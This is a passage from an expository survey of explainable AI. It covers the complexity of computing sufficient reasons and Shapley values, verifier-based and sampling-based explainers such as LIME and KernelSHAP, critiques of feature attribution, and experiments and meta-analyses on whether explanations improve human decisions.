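where z is a random input. If every input has some chance of occurring, setting δ = 1 gives back the strict definition.

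This relaxation breaks the greedy method. Suppose a rejected applicant has collateral and a guarantor but no income, and all eight possible applicants are equally likely. The model rejects five of the eight, so the probability of rejection is 5/8 with nothing fixed. Fixing the collateral lowers it to 1/2, because the model rejects only two of the four applicants with collateral. Collateral counts in an applicant's favour, so knowing about it makes the rejection harder to predict.

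If δ is 0.6 and the method starts by removing income, the remaining set contains the collateral and the guarantor, and the probability of rejection is 1/2. This is below δ, so the method keeps income. It can then drop the other two features, because nobody without an income gets a loan, and it returns {income}. But this set isn't subset-minimal, because the empty set gives a probability of rejection of 5/8, which is also above δ.

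Trying every remaining feature again would fix this case, but not every case. Suppose a bank's fraud check uses two features, the customer's home region and the payment's region, each of which is north, south or west. It passes the payment if both are north or if neither is. For a payment where both are north, keeping both features guarantees a pass. Dropping either one reduces the probability of a pass to 1/3, which is below the threshold of δ = 0.5, so the method stops with two features. But with neither feature fixed, the probability is 5/9, which is high enough. The method could find this only by dropping both features together, and with many features there are too many combinations to try.

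The empty set meets the definition whenever δ is below the overall rate of the outcome, so a lender that rejects most applicants could meet it without giving any reason for a rejection. To avoid this, a developer needs to set δ above that rate.

Marcelo Arenas and others proved in 2022 that finding even a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-hard, according to Bassan, Huang and Katz. Under the strict definition, the same task takes only polynomial time, so relaxing the definition made the problem harder in this case.

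### Explaining the whole model

Bassan, Huang and Katz found that the difficulty largely disappears for global explanations. Their global version averages the probability over all inputs x. In lending terms, we pick an applicant at random, then pick a second at random from everyone who matches the first on the features in S. The value of S is the chance that both get the same decision. For the lending model, with all eight applicants equally likely, the values are:

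| Features on which the two applicants match | Chance of the same decision |
|---|---|
| None | 17/32 |
| Collateral | 18/32 |
| Collateral, guarantor | 20/32 |
| Income | 26/32 |
| Income, collateral | 28/32 |
| All three | 32/32 |

Here adding a feature never lowers the value, a property called *monotonicity*. Knowing about the collateral makes the decision harder to predict for the rejected applicant above, but it makes decisions easier to predict on average. To prove monotonicity, let p be the probability of having the extra feature, and g₁ and g₀ the approval rates with and without it. If S is empty, adding the feature raises the value by 2p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀)², which can't be negative. For collateral, this is 2 × ½ × ½ × (½ − ¼)² = 1/32. For any other S, the gain is an average of such terms.

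Monotonicity makes the greedy method work again. With δ = 0.8, the method drops the guarantor, leaving 28/32, and then the collateral, leaving 26/32. Dropping income too would leave 17/32, which is below 0.8, so the method stops at {income}. No smaller set meets the threshold.

Nobody can average over all possible inputs to a large model, so Bassan, Huang and Katz use a dataset instead. A program compares every pair of records, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 records. The method runs in polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. Finding a subset-minimal *local* reason for a network is still NP-hard with the same kind of data.

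Finding the smallest global set is harder, and the size of each feature's gain matters. In the table, collateral adds 1/32 to the value of the empty set, 2/32 to that of {income} and 4/32 to that of {income, guarantor}. A value is *supermodular* if a feature's gain never shrinks as the set grows. The global value for contrastive reasons is the chance that the decision changes when we redraw the features in S at random and keep the rest. This value is *submodular*, meaning that a feature's gain never grows as the set does. Here collateral adds 4/32 to the value of the empty set, 2/32 to that of {guarantor} and 1/32 to that of {income, guarantor}.

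When gains shrink, it works well to start with the empty set and keep adding the feature with the largest gain. A feature that adds little now won't add more later, so this method can't miss a very valuable one. The set it finds is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For sufficient reasons, the gains grow instead, and two features may add little separately but a lot together. The guarantee is therefore weaker and depends on how steeply the gains grow. For local reasons, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest unless P equals NP.

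The guarantees about the smallest set assume that the features are statistically independent. Bassan, Huang and Katz give an example with two correlated features in which the gains no longer behave this way. Income and collateral are correlated among real applicants, because those with high incomes are more likely to own property they can offer. The result about subset-minimal sets doesn't need independence.

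Using a dataset also changes what a guarantee means. If no two people in the lender's records have exactly the same income, matching on income picks out a single record, which must get the same decision as itself. Income then has a perfect value of 1 even if the model ignores it. A developer would have to group incomes into bands for the result to mean much.

A global reason also answers a different question from an explanation of a single decision. The bank's auditors may want to know that income settles most decisions, but a rejected applicant wants an explanation of one decision, which remains hard to compute.

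### Networks that add up their features

Another way to make local explanations easier is to restrict the model. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The model approves the applicant if the score is at least zero. Each small network can learn a complicated curve, so the model is more flexible than a points system, but the effect of one feature on the score never depends on another feature.

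Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find the smallest sufficient reason. They rely on a *verifier*, a program that tries either to prove that a network's output stays the same throughout a region of inputs or to find an input in that region where it changes. The region usually contains only inputs close to the original one, so the guarantee covers small changes to the other features and not every possible value. For an approved applicant, the method has three steps:

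1. For each feature, use the verifier to estimate how far its contribution could fall. Narrow the estimates until the ranges for different features no longer overlap.
2. Sort the features by how far their contributions could fall.
3. Find how many features from the top of the list have to stay fixed, using a binary search. Check the top half first, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on.

With sixty features, the search needs about six checks of the whole model. It finds the smallest set because fixing a feature with a larger possible fall always protects the approval at least as well as fixing one with a smaller fall. The features of an ordinary network can't be ranked this way, because the importance of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

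On a breast cancer dataset, the new explanations averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds each to compute. Two versions of the greedy method, which used different feature orders, averaged more than 16 features and took over 10 minutes. On home-equity loan data, the new explanations were also shorter, averaging 5.6 features compared with 9.5 and 15.6, but they took 318 seconds, longer than either greedy version.

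But a model that adds up one score per feature can't represent some simple rules, such as the fraud check that passes a payment when both regions are north or neither is. Refaeli and colleagues therefore let each score depend on a group of features, which makes finding the smallest sufficient reason Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even when the groups have a small fixed size.

Even small groups can make the problem hard, because they can overlap and a choice that suits one group may not suit the next. Similarly, the satisfiability problem in logic is NP-complete even when each condition has only three variables.

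The problem stops being hard if the groups overlap little enough. Refaeli and colleagues link any two features that appear in the same group, so that linked features form clusters. If no cluster has more than a small fixed number of features, the number of checks is again proportional to the size of the model, and the method finds the smallest sufficient reason. Sixty features in thirty separate pairs meet this condition. If the pairs instead form a chain, with feature 1 linked to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, all sixty features fall into one cluster and the method loses its advantage.

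For models with more overlap, they use a stricter definition called *strong sufficiency*, in which a feature outside the explanation may take a different value in each group. Suppose such a feature appears in two groups. If its value is 0, the first group contributes −2 and the second 3. If its value is 1, the first contributes 3 and the second −2. The total is 1 either way, so the model approves. Under strong sufficiency, the feature could be 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, giving −4 and a refusal. No real input can have both values, so the stricter definition rejects some valid explanations, but it lets a program analyse each group separately.

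Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine datasets against two greedy methods. With small clusters, their explanations were the shortest on all nine datasets and the quickest to compute on seven. On German credit data, these explanations contained 31% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 66% for the greedy methods, and took less than 4 minutes to compute, compared with 27 and 51. Strong sufficiency was the quickest on eight datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four. Increasing the group size from two to four raised accuracy at predicting bicycle rentals from 91.6% to 93.0%, but with groups of four the method no longer finished on every input.

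### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

Nearly all the networks people actually train could still be easy to explain, despite the hardness theorems. Runtimes give some idea of whether they are.

*VeriX* (2022), by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, describes an explainer that uses a verifier to check one pixel at a time. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, most checks took about a hundredth of a second and a full explanation took under 3 minutes. For a convolutional network, the type more common for images, most checks took half a second and an explanation took 83 minutes. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, an explanation took 3.6 hours.

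So no single check on these networks came close to the worst case, and the explanations were slow largely because they needed many checks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compares *VeriX* with a method that makes a single, more general query. The comparison uses digit images ranging from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, which raises the number of pixels to check from 100 to 2,500. The single-query method avoids this growth, but it produces a different kind of explanation and slows down more as the network gets deeper.

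Some checks on larger networks are hard. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) gave a verifier 60 seconds per check. If the verifier runs out of time, the standard method keeps the pixel being checked, because the verifier hasn't shown that it is safe to drop. The explanation is still a sufficient reason under small changes, but it may contain many unnecessary pixels.

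They propose sorting the pixels into three groups instead: pixels that are safe to vary, pixels for which the verifier found a change that alters the label, and pixels it couldn't decide. Undecided pixels may keep varying during later checks, and changes that alter the label are easier to find when more pixels vary at once. The results below are averages over ten images for a network with about 25,000 non-linear units.

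| Images and method | Time per image | Pixels in the explanation | Verifier found a change that alters the label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 45 minutes | 248 | 0 | 248 |
| Digits, three groups | 10 minutes | 255 | 160 | 94 |
| Photographs, standard | 2.5 hours | 461 | 0 | 461 |
| Photographs, three groups | 19 minutes | 462 | 210 | 252 |

With the standard method, the verifier ran out of time on every pixel that ended up in the explanation, so after two and a half hours the method hadn't shown that any of the 461 pixels was necessary. On a network with 230,000 units, it took more than 7 hours per photograph. The three-group method is an improvement, and it gives the same answer as the standard definition whenever the verifier finishes every check. But on photographs it still left more than half of the explanation undecided.

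These are also favourable conditions. The developers of both networks had trained them to resist small changes to the image, which is the property the verifier tries to prove. The larger network has 17 million learned numbers, which is very few by current standards. All these image explainers aim only for subset-minimal sets and allow only small changes to each pixel, up to 3% in the *VeriX* timing tests.

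Worst-case results are therefore a poor guide to how hard individual checks on small networks are in practice, but they remain relevant to the task as a whole. Researchers have made exact explanations feasible mostly by changing the problem, for example by looking for a subset-minimal set instead of the smallest one, or by choosing a model whose structure makes the smallest set easy to find. The second option looks good for a lender with a few dozen features. If an additive model predicts well enough, the lender can compute the smallest sufficient reason within minutes.

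The lender could save more time by replacing the verifier with sampling. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced test points, which cut the time per explanation from minutes to between 5 and 7 seconds. But when they checked these explanations with the verifier, only 31% on one credit dataset and 25% on the other were sufficient.

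## What is lost when an explanation is approximated?

The two best-known explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, also usually rely on sampling. Both produce feature attributions.

### Dividing the credit among features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the model's output.

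Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input and the others take values from some background distribution. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, define a feature's score as the amount it adds to v when it joins the features before it, averaged over every order in which the features could join. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

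φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i.

The lending model approves anyone with an income AND (collateral OR a guarantor). Take the applicant who has all three, and suppose each absent feature is equally likely to be yes or no:

| Features kept | v, the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Income | 3/4 |
| Collateral | 1/2 |
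| Guarantor | 1/2 |
| Income, collateral | 1 |
| Income, guarantor | 1 |
| Collateral, guarantor | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

The three features can be added in six orders. Income adds 3/8 in the two orders where it comes first and 1/2 in the other four, so its average is 11/24. Collateral adds 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, 1/4 in the one order where it comes second after income, and nothing in the other three, so its average is 1/12. The guarantor's average is also 1/12. The three averages add up to 5/8, which is this applicant's certain approval (1) minus the average approval rate (3/8).

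A program that follows the definition needs v for every set of features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets.

### When exact values are affordable

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when the features are statistically independent, computing Shapley values and computing the model's average output are equally hard, so the values can be computed efficiently for any model whose average can. One half of the proof is easy, because the Shapley values add up to the output minus the average, and subtracting their sum from the output therefore gives the average.

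The other half recovers the Shapley values from a small number of averages. Suppose the applicant has an income, so approval depends only on collateral or a guarantor. Now raise the probability of each of these from ½ to (½ + z)/(1 + z). The approval rate multiplied by (1 + z)² is then

¾ + 2z + z².

The coefficients are the totals of v that the Shapley formula uses: ¾ when neither feature is fixed, 2 for the two cases where one is fixed, and 1 when both are. A program that can compute only approval rates can try three values of z and solve for the three coefficients. The number of z values required grows in proportion to the number of features, rather than doubling with each added feature.

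If all inputs are equally likely, the average output of a yes-or-no model is the fraction of inputs it approves. The earlier results on counting therefore apply to Shapley values, which are easy to compute for decision trees and #P-hard for points systems and neural networks. Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove #P-hardness for logistic regression, which turns a points total into a probability. Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, which outputs the total itself. So even a model simple enough to apply with a calculator may have Shapley values that no known algorithm can compute quickly.

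### The choice of background

The values above assume that absent features are random, but a developer can instead take them from one reference input, a method called baseline SHAP. For the same model and approved applicant, income gets 2/3 and collateral and the guarantor get 1/6 each if the reference is an applicant with none of the three. If the reference is an applicant who has only an income, income gets 0 and the other two get 1/2 each. The two references correspond to different contrast classes in van Fraassen's sense, and an explanation that doesn't state its reference is hard to interpret.

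When features are correlated, SHAP values also depend on how absent features are filled in. Suppose a different model approves anyone with an income and ignores collateral, and half of all applicants have both while the other half have neither. *Interventional* SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the ones that are kept, so for an applicant with both, income gets 1/2 and collateral gets 0. *Conditional* SHAP fills them in only from applicants who match on the kept features. Collateral then reveals income, so each feature gets 1/4. This credits collateral even though the model never uses it. The interventional version avoids that problem but relies on applicants who don't exist, such as someone with an income and no collateral.

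The choice of Shapley values also affects how hard they are to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that for decision trees, with background data taken from a dataset, conditional values are NP-hard to compute, but interventional and baseline values take polynomial time. The same fast methods work for groups of trees whose outputs are added together, but not for groups that vote on a label. For neural networks, even baseline values are hard to compute. Popular SHAP tools typically compute interventional values.

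### Exact values for neural networks

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) says that exact calculation is generally feasible only when a model has structure that an algorithm can exploit. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, looked for such structure in binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. Exact values can be computed in polynomial time if the layers have a fixed maximum width, but limiting the number of layers doesn't help.

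*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, which doesn't restrict the network. It groups the sets of features, for example putting together all sets that include income but not collateral. It then uses techniques from neural network verification to calculate the most and the least that a feature could add within each group. If the two numbers are far apart, the program splits the group on another feature. The two numbers coincide when the network behaves linearly throughout a group, so the program doesn't have to examine the sets in that group one by one.

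The standard program, which tries every set, was faster for up to 2²⁰ sets but ran out of memory beyond that. The new program found exact values for up to 2²⁵ sets, taking about five minutes at that size. On a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't get to within 1%. It also failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer features. On an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares, it found exact values in only 34 seconds, because the output was the same for a great many sets. As with sufficient reasons, the number of features doesn't reliably predict how long an exact calculation will take, though all these networks are small.

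### How LIME and sampling-based SHAP work

Most people who explain a large model use estimates. LIME gets them by fitting a linear formula to the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) write this as choosing the weights w that minimise

(1/m) Σ π(zⱼ) [f(zⱼ) − w·zⱼ]² + a penalty for complexity,

where f is the model, z₁ to zₘ are the altered copies and π gives closer copies more weight. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, fits a formula in the same way. It chooses the weighting so that the fitted formula would give the exact Shapley values if the sample covered every set of features.

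The copies are random, so the results contain sampling error. A simple estimator for the lending model picks a random order and a random background applicant, then checks whether adding the income turns a refusal into an approval. The share of draws in which it does estimates the true value, 11/24. With 100 draws, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05, and each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many draws. Collateral and the guarantor have the same true value, but a run of 100 draws will usually give one a higher estimate, and the next run may reverse their ranking.

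A single run of KernelSHAP also gives no indication of how far its estimates are from the exact values. To find out, Boetius and colleagues repeated KernelSHAP 100 times on a dataset of mushrooms, using the largest samples that fitted in memory. This took 346 seconds, while their exact method took 25. On a dataset of credit card defaults, repeating KernelSHAP was slightly faster than the exact method.

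The altered copies may also be unlike any input the model will receive in actual use. Koriche and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others showing that people can manipulate explanations of this kind. For example, a lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the odd combinations of features that the explainer generates.

Even a perfect sample leaves an error from the fit, because a linear formula can't represent features that interact. If all eight possible applicants count equally, the best linear formula for the lending model is

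−¼ + ¾ income + ¼ collateral + ¼ guarantor.

For an applicant with only an income, this gives ½, although the model refuses that applicant outright. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) fits a more flexible formula whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, and reports that this is 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at similar accuracy. The values are exact for the fitted formula, but the explanation can be wrong wherever the formula differs from the model.

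Some instability remains however much computation is available. If income and savings carry nearly the same information, a bank that retrains its model may get one that relies on income the first time and on savings the next, with equally good predictions. A ranking of features by importance has to change between the two models to be faithful to each, so it can't also be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. One option is to leave such features tied.

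### Explanations that miss the prediction they explain

The linear formula gave ½ for an applicant whom the model refuses, so it was wrong about the decision it was supposed to explain. Koriche and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained neural networks on 16 datasets and used LIME to explain ten predictions from each, allowing five non-zero weights and 5,000 altered copies per explanation. LIME's formula differed from the network's prediction in all 160 cases. The average difference on a dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, on a scale where the two possible labels are −1 and +1.

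Their own explanations are also linear formulas with at most five non-zero weights, but these must reproduce the prediction exactly. They call this constraint anchoring. They compared the methods on two kinds of error:

- *Fidelity error* is the formula's average squared error, divided by four, over random inputs near the original.
- *Relevance error* considers only inputs to which the formula gives the same value as the original. For a yes-or-no model, it is the probability that such an input gets a different label.

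| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Personal income | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Reoffending | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| California house prices | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

LIME often had a slightly lower fidelity error, as expected, since it doesn't have to match the original prediction. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. Results varied a lot between inputs, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the result for any one dataset. Someone reading an explanation of a loan decision probably cares more about relevance error, because it concerns the cases that the explanation treats as similar to theirs.

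Minimising relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise fidelity error instead. They prove that a low fidelity error also limits relevance error for anchored explanations. With their settings, relevance error can be at most 4.79 times fidelity error, and in their experiments the ratio stayed below 2. LIME has no such guarantee, and its ratio reached 5.22 on the dataset with the most features.

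Anchored explanations can be computed quickly if they are approximated. An exact solver found the best anchored explanation in every case with up to 69 yes-or-no features, but on larger problems it nearly always reached its two-minute limit. An approximate method took at most 0.141 seconds, even with 1,652 features, and its fidelity error was never more than 6% higher. Some of the difference in speed is because only the approximate method ran on a graphics processor.

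### The cost of querying a large language model

Running a small network five thousand times takes very little computation, but a large language model has to process another document for each altered copy. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's law governs it. If each word is a feature, LIME has to estimate 6,000 weights. With 1,000 altered copies, the model has to process large parts of the contract a thousand times, and LIME still has only one answer for every six weights it must estimate.

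Liu and colleagues first narrow the search with a smaller model that takes less compute. They run LIME on this model to score the contract's paragraphs, keep the highest-scoring ones, and score the sentences within those. They then query the large model, altering words in the remaining passages and leaving the rest of the contract unchanged.

Liu and colleagues scored each explanation by a form of comprehensiveness. They deleted the highest-ranked words, measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell, and averaged the result over deletions of 1 to 100 words. On contracts, ordinary LIME with 1,000 copies scored 0, as did an explanation taken entirely from the small model, even with 10,000 copies. The combined method, which used the small model only for the narrowing, scored 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for DeepSeek V3. Using the large model for the narrowing as well gave 0.49 and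 0.54, so narrowing with the small model lowered the quality very little. Liu and colleagues say that it saves a notable number of queries to the large model, but they don't give totals.

When the method listed twice as many words as lawyers had highlighted as evidence, it found 91% of the lawyers' words. This is useful to someone checking a contract, but it shows agreement with the lawyers, not faithfulness to the model. The main risk comes from using the small model to narrow down which clauses to alter. If the large model relies on a clause that the small model does not, the method never alters that clause, so the explanation can't include it.

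### What exact values can't tell you

More computation can reduce sampling error, but some critics argue that even exact Shapley values mislead people. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the background. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

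"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. These include telling whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the feature has any effect near the input.

An attribution can satisfy completeness without showing how a small change in a feature would affect the score. Suppose a credit score depends only on debt, an applicant scores 0.7, and the average score is 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to debt to equal the difference, 0.2. It is 0.2 whether borrowing slightly more would raise or lower the applicant's score, partly because it depends on the average, and therefore on people whose debts are very different from the applicant's.

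The theorem concerns the worst case over all the models in a class, so defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that trained models may be better behaved. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. A better reply is that 0.2 correctly answers a different question, which is how far the applicant's debt moves the score from the average. The mistake is then in what people infer from the value, and people do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the overall result.

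The theorem doesn't cover linear models, where attributions do show how the output changes. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether more debt would lower the score, a bank can raise the debt in small steps and check whether the score falls. This may also take fewer queries than estimating Shapley values.

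The other criticism compares Shapley values with sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They present a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features.

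This can happen with a slightly different lender, which approves everyone who has never defaulted on a loan and requires an income, collateral and a guarantor from everyone who has. Suppose an applicant has a past default and all three of the others. Those three guarantee approval with or without the default, and no smaller set of the applicant's features does, so the default is irrelevant. With a uniform background, however, the default's Shapley value is −17/64, which is larger in magnitude than the 15/64 that each of the other three features gets.

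This isn't obviously a fault, because a past default does make approval much less likely with this lender. An applicant might well want to know that it counted against them, which the negative sign shows. Marques-Silva and Huang reject that kind of defence in their own example because the irrelevant feature plays no part in fixing or changing the prediction. The same is true of the default. Erasing it would leave the applicant approved, so someone who wants to know what the approval depends on would be misled by seeing it at the top of the list.

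Shapley values are harder to defend in another of the critics' cases. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero when it raises the output alongside some sets of features and lowers it alongside others, so that the effects cancel out. Most people would take a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how often this happens in trained models to later research.

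## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even exact Shapley values can mislead people. Researchers can't determine how often this happens from theorems, so they have to give people explanations and see what people do with them.

They also have to decide what counts as help, because a useful explanation could do at least five things:

| What the explanation helps someone do | Example from lending | What researchers can measure |
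|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | Say whether it would approve an applicant without collateral | Share of the model's outputs that people guess correctly |
| Decide better | Choose which applicants get loans, with the model's advice | Share of correct decisions |
| Rely on the model only when it is right | Follow its good advice and overrule its bad advice | How often people follow right and wrong advice, counted separately |
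| Find its faults | Notice that the model ignores existing debts | Share of known faults that people find |
| Contest its decision | Notice that the lender overlooked a guarantor | Whether people spot the error and get it corrected |

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. A loan officer might predict a model's outputs perfectly but make no better decisions, because they may still not know when the model is wrong.

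*Appropriate reliance* means relying on a model only when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude, and from following advice often. Suppose a model gives correct yes-or-no advice in 70 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 58 of the 70 correct recommendations and overrules 14 of the 30 wrong ones, so 72 decisions are correct. With explanations, the officer follows 62 of the correct recommendations but overrules only 10 of the wrong ones. The officer now follows the model 82 times instead of 74, but still makes 72 correct decisions.

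Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### Studies with and without people

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in 2017:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on the people who would use them, doing their real task, such as loan officers assessing applications.
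- *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but gives them a simplified task. The participants are often members of the public.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no human subjects. Researchers measure a formal property of the explanation, such as its length or how closely it matches the model.

A study without human subjects can show that an explanation is faithful, short or quick to compute. It supports a claim about usefulness only if other research has shown that the property it measured helps people.

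Such a study can also show how much an explanation could help at best. If that potential is close to zero, there is little point in recruiting participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) separates this potential value from the value people actually get. It reanalyzed two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on classifying the sentiment of texts, and found that most of the potential value lay in helping people use information already in the text. This could have raised their accuracy by roughly 10% and 15%, respectively, over what they achieved with the AI's prediction alone.

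Testing explanations on people doesn't guarantee a relevant result. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zana Buçinca and others in which results on substitute tasks didn't predict results on the actual decisions, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't predict their performance.

### An experiment with 320 people

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, using two datasets. In one, participants judged from facts such as age and education whether a person's income was above a threshold. In the other, they judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. The language model GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case and was right about 67% to 76% of the time.

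For each dataset, one group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. This made eight conditions with 40 people in each. Every participant completed six practice rounds and then made 20 decisions, learning after each decision whether it was correct.

The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44) or on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The main analysis didn't confirm Marusich and colleagues' prediction that persuasive explanations would lower accuracy. Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI. Participants who saw neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and the effect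 seemed weaker for extremely persuasive ones.

To see why following the AI more often didn't improve accuracy, the researchers looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones, as in the loan officer's case. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30% among those who saw only the prediction, 31% with neutral explanations and 23% with persuasive ones, but this difference wasn't significant.

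The experiment may have missed a small benefit from explanations, because only 80 people read each type. GPT-4o also gave its answer before its reasons, and explanations written in that order tend to leave out what caused the answer. Faithful explanations might have helped more, though participants would have had no obvious way to tell them from unfaithful ones.

### What the pooled studies show

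A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can detect smaller effects. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine suitable articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 27. Both meta-analyses compared AI advice with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one, and to no AI at all. The table gives differences in performance in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

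| Meta-analysis | Explained advice compared with no AI | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People do much better with explained AI advice than without AI, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice. Adding the explanation raises accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which is 0.9 percentage points if the standard deviation between people is 10 points.

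Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference.

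Large positive and negative effects can average out to near zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be between −0.59 and 0.74.

The most recent pooled evidence covers generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger improvement, because the studies also differed in other ways and people with AI were compared to unaided people, not to people who got the same advice without an explanation.

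*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes such discouraging averages to the neglect of how people learn. Someone who works with a model for months may learn where it fails, but an experiment with 20 decisions can't show this, even if participants get feedback after each one.

### Where explanations have helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found opposite results on two tasks. In one, people worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern. In a study of 27 people, accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. A second study of this task, with 100 people, also found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the answer.

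The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of them, and each group had 20 people:

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and its probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
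| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations improved both kinds of reliance. People who read them did better than the AI alone, but still missed more than half of its errors. The explanations probably helped because readers can check an argument about a short text against the text itself, whereas they can't easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern. But Cohen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so some of the difference between the two tasks may come from the quality of the explanations.

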